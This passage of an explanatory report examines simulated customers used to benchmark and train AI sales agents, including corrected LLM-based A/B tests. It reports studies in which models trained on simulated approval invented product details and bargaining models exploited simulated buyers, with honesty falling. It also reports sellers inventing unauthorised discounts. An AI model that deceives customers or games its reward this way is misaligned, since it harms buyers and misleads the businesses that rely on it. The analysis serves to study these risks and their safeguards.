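The comparison with Javo's starting model is the most useful because it shows that training added 1.28 points. A lead over another company's model could come from a better starting model.

In Tannenbaum's results, every model scored 0.12 to 0.16 points higher when GPT-4o played the customer, a surprisingly uniform gap between the two simulated customers. In Su and colleagues' English results, the same change of customer moved scores by anything from −0.23 to +0.88. Tannenbaum averaged three runs, which reduces random variation but would not remove a real difference in how the customers react to particular sellers. Tannenbaum's paper doesn't explain why the gap is so uniform.

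Javo beat the best general-purpose model in the benchmark, and it also beat GPT-5.2 on real websites. This agreement is weak evidence for the benchmark, because a random guess about which of two sellers is better would be right half the time.

The benchmark did worse on the harder test of predicting how Javo's sales would compare with those of human staff. Javo scored 0.88 points higher than people with one to three years' experience and 0.80 points higher than the best general-purpose model. If equal gaps in score meant equal gaps in sales, Javo should have outsold ordinary chat staff by about as much as it outsold GPT-5.2. But among visitors who wrote a message, it converted 21.6% more than GPT-5.2 and only 0.5% more than staff.

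Some of the staff in the trial had more experience than the sellers in the benchmark, and they knew their shop's products, whereas the benchmark's sellers had only a product sheet. Simulated customers and automated judges may also respond better to text written by models. Whatever the reason, a company that used the benchmark to decide whether to replace its staff would have expected a larger gain than the trial found.

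### Correcting simulated responses with real ones

Companies can also run A/B tests on simulated customers by asking a model how people would respond to each version of a headline or web page. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify set out when such a test gives the right answer about real people. They mention AgentA/B, a system that sent 1,000 simulated shoppers to Amazon's website. The simulated shoppers reacted to design changes in the same direction as people but explored the site differently.

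The simulated responses do not have to match human ones. Like the early signals in a surrogate index, they can stand in for human responses once researchers have used past tests on real people to convert them into predictions:

effect = average of μ(x, y*) for version B − average of μ(x, y*) for version A

Here y* is the model's predicted response, and x is other known facts, such as headline length. The function μ gives the average human response in past tests when the model made such a prediction. Suppose a model predicts click-through rates of 1.0% for a lamp shop's headline A and 0.8% for headline B. If real rates in past tests were usually twice the predicted rates, the corrected rates are 2.0% and 1.6%. The estimated effect of switching to B then changes from −0.2 to −0.4 percentage points.

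This calculation is valid under two conditions:

- Surrogacy: among headlines with the same x and y*, knowing which version people saw gives no further information about how they responded. The condition fails if headlines that mention a free gift get more clicks than others with the same prediction.
- Comparability: the relationship between predicted and human responses is the same in the new test as in the past ones. A relationship learned from people sharing stories on Facebook may not hold for hospital buyers.

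Random variation in the model's answers also matters. In the simplest version of the theory, the corrected test recovers only this share of the true effect:

R = signal ÷ (signal + noise ÷ K)

The signal is the variance in the model's average predictions, the noise is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers averaged. If signal and noise are equal, one answer recovers 50% of the effect and an average of ten recovers 91%. Averaging does not correct mistakes the model makes every time.

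Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 of Upworthy's headline tests, each comparing a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. Questions lowered the click-through rate among real readers by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, asked ten times about each headline, correctly predicted a fall without having seen any results, but put it at 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. To check whether the model had memorised the headlines, the researchers gave it the first four words of each. They found little sign that it had.

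A simple linear correction increased the estimate to 0.056 points, and two more flexible methods produced 0.079 and 0.072. The flexible methods' estimates are only 68% and 62% of the effect, although Persson and colleagues say these methods closed the gap because the remaining difference could be due to chance. These figures are averages over hundreds of tests, so they show that a model can help estimate whether questions work in general, but not that it can pick the better of two particular headlines.

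A company can test the surrogacy condition on old experiments, but passing that test doesn't guarantee that the condition holds for a new kind of message. Persson and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot with real people, chosen to keep this total low:

expected loss = n × c + N × ℓ × P

In this formula, n is the number of people in the pilot, c is the cost per person, N is the number who will eventually get the message, ℓ is the loss per person from a wrong decision, and P is the probability of a serious error. Suppose the lamp shop plans to email 100,000 people, a wrong decision would cost it 10 cents per person, and relying on the simulation alone carries a 30% chance of serious error. The expected loss is $3,000. If a pilot with 5,000 people at 5 cents each lowers the chance of error to 20%, the expected loss plus the cost of the pilot is $2,250.

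### Surveys with simulated shoppers

Market researchers often ask people how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Language models given a shopper's profile can answer the same question, but their ratings tend to bunch together or lean to one side. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) proposes letting the model answer in words. Software then turns the answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares it with a reference sentence for each point on the scale. An answer such as "I might try it if it were cheaper" would probably be close to the sentence for 3.

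This method aims to make models use rating scales the way a human survey panel does. Even a perfect match would reproduce the panel's faults. In El Fraihi and colleagues' trial, for example, the survey poorly predicted which ad text people engaged with on Meta's platforms. To show that simulated shoppers predict sales, researchers would have to compare the simulated answers with what people later bought.

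Models have been fairly good at forecasting the results of other survey experiments. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a study of 70 such experiments in which GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. A high correlation means that the model could tell large effects from small ones, but not necessarily that it got their sizes right, as the 39% in the Upworthy tests illustrates.

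### Training a seller on simulated approval

El and Zou trained two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the choices of simulated customers. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, based on the product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, who read the pitches for each product and each chose one. The model then learned to imitate the pitch that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments on the pitches.

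El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misleading claims. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with simulated customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of by a short biography.

| Customers | Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
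|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Biographies | Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Demographics | Llama, imitation | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |
| Demographics | Qwen, imitation | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
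| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 percentage points in sales with a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, while the other gained 5.9 points with a 14.0% rise. These sales gains are the margins by which the trained models beat an even split, not increases in actual purchases.

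The 14.0% increase is fragile because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches. In that check, GPT-4o flagged 18 pitches by the untrained model and 28 by the trained one. In each of the other two, it flagged 26 pitches by each model. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57% after imitation training, but only from about nine to 15, and with almost no gain in customers' choices.

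The overall pattern is more convincing than the headline figures. Misleading pitches increased in all eight comparisons, although these are not all independent because several share the same untrained model. The clearest case is Llama with text feedback and demographic customers, where the average count rose from 25 to about 37 and all three checks showed an increase. More successful training did not consistently produce more deception, as Qwen's largest gain in choices came with its smallest rise in misleading pitches.

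Real people also preferred descriptions by one of the trained models, Llama with text feedback. When asked which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The simulation predicted human preferences well in this case, but the people were judging text, much like the simulated customers, and did not receive the products.

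### Why approval can reward a false claim

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", a detail that was not in the product description. A simulated customer reads the pitches but cannot examine the case, so it cannot tell an invented detail from a true one, and the invented detail may make the pitch more appealing.

Suppose 2% of pitches contain a false claim, and these win 60% of the time against truthful ones. About 2.4% of the winning pitches will then contain a false claim. A model trained to imitate the winners will make slightly more false claims, and another round of training would raise the share to about 2.9%. This can happen even if nobody deliberately rewards lying, as long as the customers prefer these pitches and don't find out that the claims are false.

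Real customers sometimes find out after the sale, and someone who receives a hard plastic case may return it or leave a bad review. A model trained only on the initial choice gets no feedback from this. Training on real clicks has the same weakness, but a simulation makes it worse by removing the later consequences altogether, unless its designers add them.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found a similar effect in bargaining. Two models haggled over cheap goods such as rice, each with a private price limit. If the seller would accept $1 and the buyer would pay $2, the possible gain to divide between them was $1. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, with no reward for deception. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% to 47% of the possible gain. Their honesty, which GPT-5.2 rated from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), fell by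 up to 0.72 points.

In the most extreme case, the average price exceeded the most the buyer was supposed to pay, so the buyer lost money. People make bad purchases too, but few would keep paying $2.10 for rice they could get elsewhere for $2. The seller had exploited a flaw in the simulated buyer, much as an ad-writing model can exploit flaws in its reward model.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in training

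El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but misleading pitches increased anyway. In SalesLLM, sellers occasionally invented discounts despite instructions to follow the product sheet. Miceli-Barone and colleagues penalised their model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as Meta did with its ad writer, but honesty still fell.

Training models to follow shops' rules looks more promising. A version of Javo trained without examples of following these rules scored 0.12 points higher on SalesLLM than the full version, a difference small enough to be chance, but its pass rate on τ-bench was 15 percentage points lower. The rule training therefore did little harm to performance in simulated sales. τ-bench does not measure honesty directly, but in a field trial on real websites, Javo also made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2. The trial did not include the version without rule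 training, so it can't show how much of that difference the training caused.

Software can also check claims before a customer sees them, as the filter on Javo's websites did for prices, discounts and policies. A similar check against the product description could have caught the silicone case, but it would be less useful for vague phrases such as "high-quality materials", which no description clearly contradicts.

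Other safeguards come from outside the seller. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training a model on election content, but they found no comparable limit for sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that online marketplaces penalise the reputation of dishonest agents, so that a false claim would hurt the agent even if it won the sale.

### When a simulation adds information

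Increasing the number of simulated buyers from 100 to 10,000 gives a more precise estimate of how the model portrays buyers. If it wrongly portrays hospital managers as liking short emails, the error will affect all 10,000 responses, and a narrow confidence interval will make the result look well supported. Repeating the test with a different model as the customer is an inexpensive check. If the ranking changes, at least one simulation is wrong, but an unchanged ranking could still be wrong because models with similar training could produce the same error.

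Some failures can be identified even if the simulated buyer is unrealistic. For example, offering a discount that the shop never authorised breaks the shop's rules, whatever the customer would have done next. Simulated customers are well suited to finding such failures because they can test a seller in thousands of awkward conversations without annoying real customers.

Predicting what will sell is harder, especially for a business sales team with few contracts. Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind simulation are hardest to justify where it promises the greatest benefit. The team could use real replies, which are more common than contracts, to correct the simulated ones. Its predictions would then depend on how well simulated replies match real ones and how well real replies predict contracts.

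Suppose simulated replies have a correlation of 0.5 with real replies, real replies have a correlation of 0.5 with contracts, and simulated replies are related to contracts only through real replies. The correlation between simulated replies and contracts is then 0.25. A year of contract data did no better in the earlier example of ten competing emails (about 0.21), so even a mediocre simulation could be as useful as a year of that data. The team would still need real replies to check the first correlation and many more contracts to check the second. Both could weaken if the team trained its model to score well with the simulated buyers.
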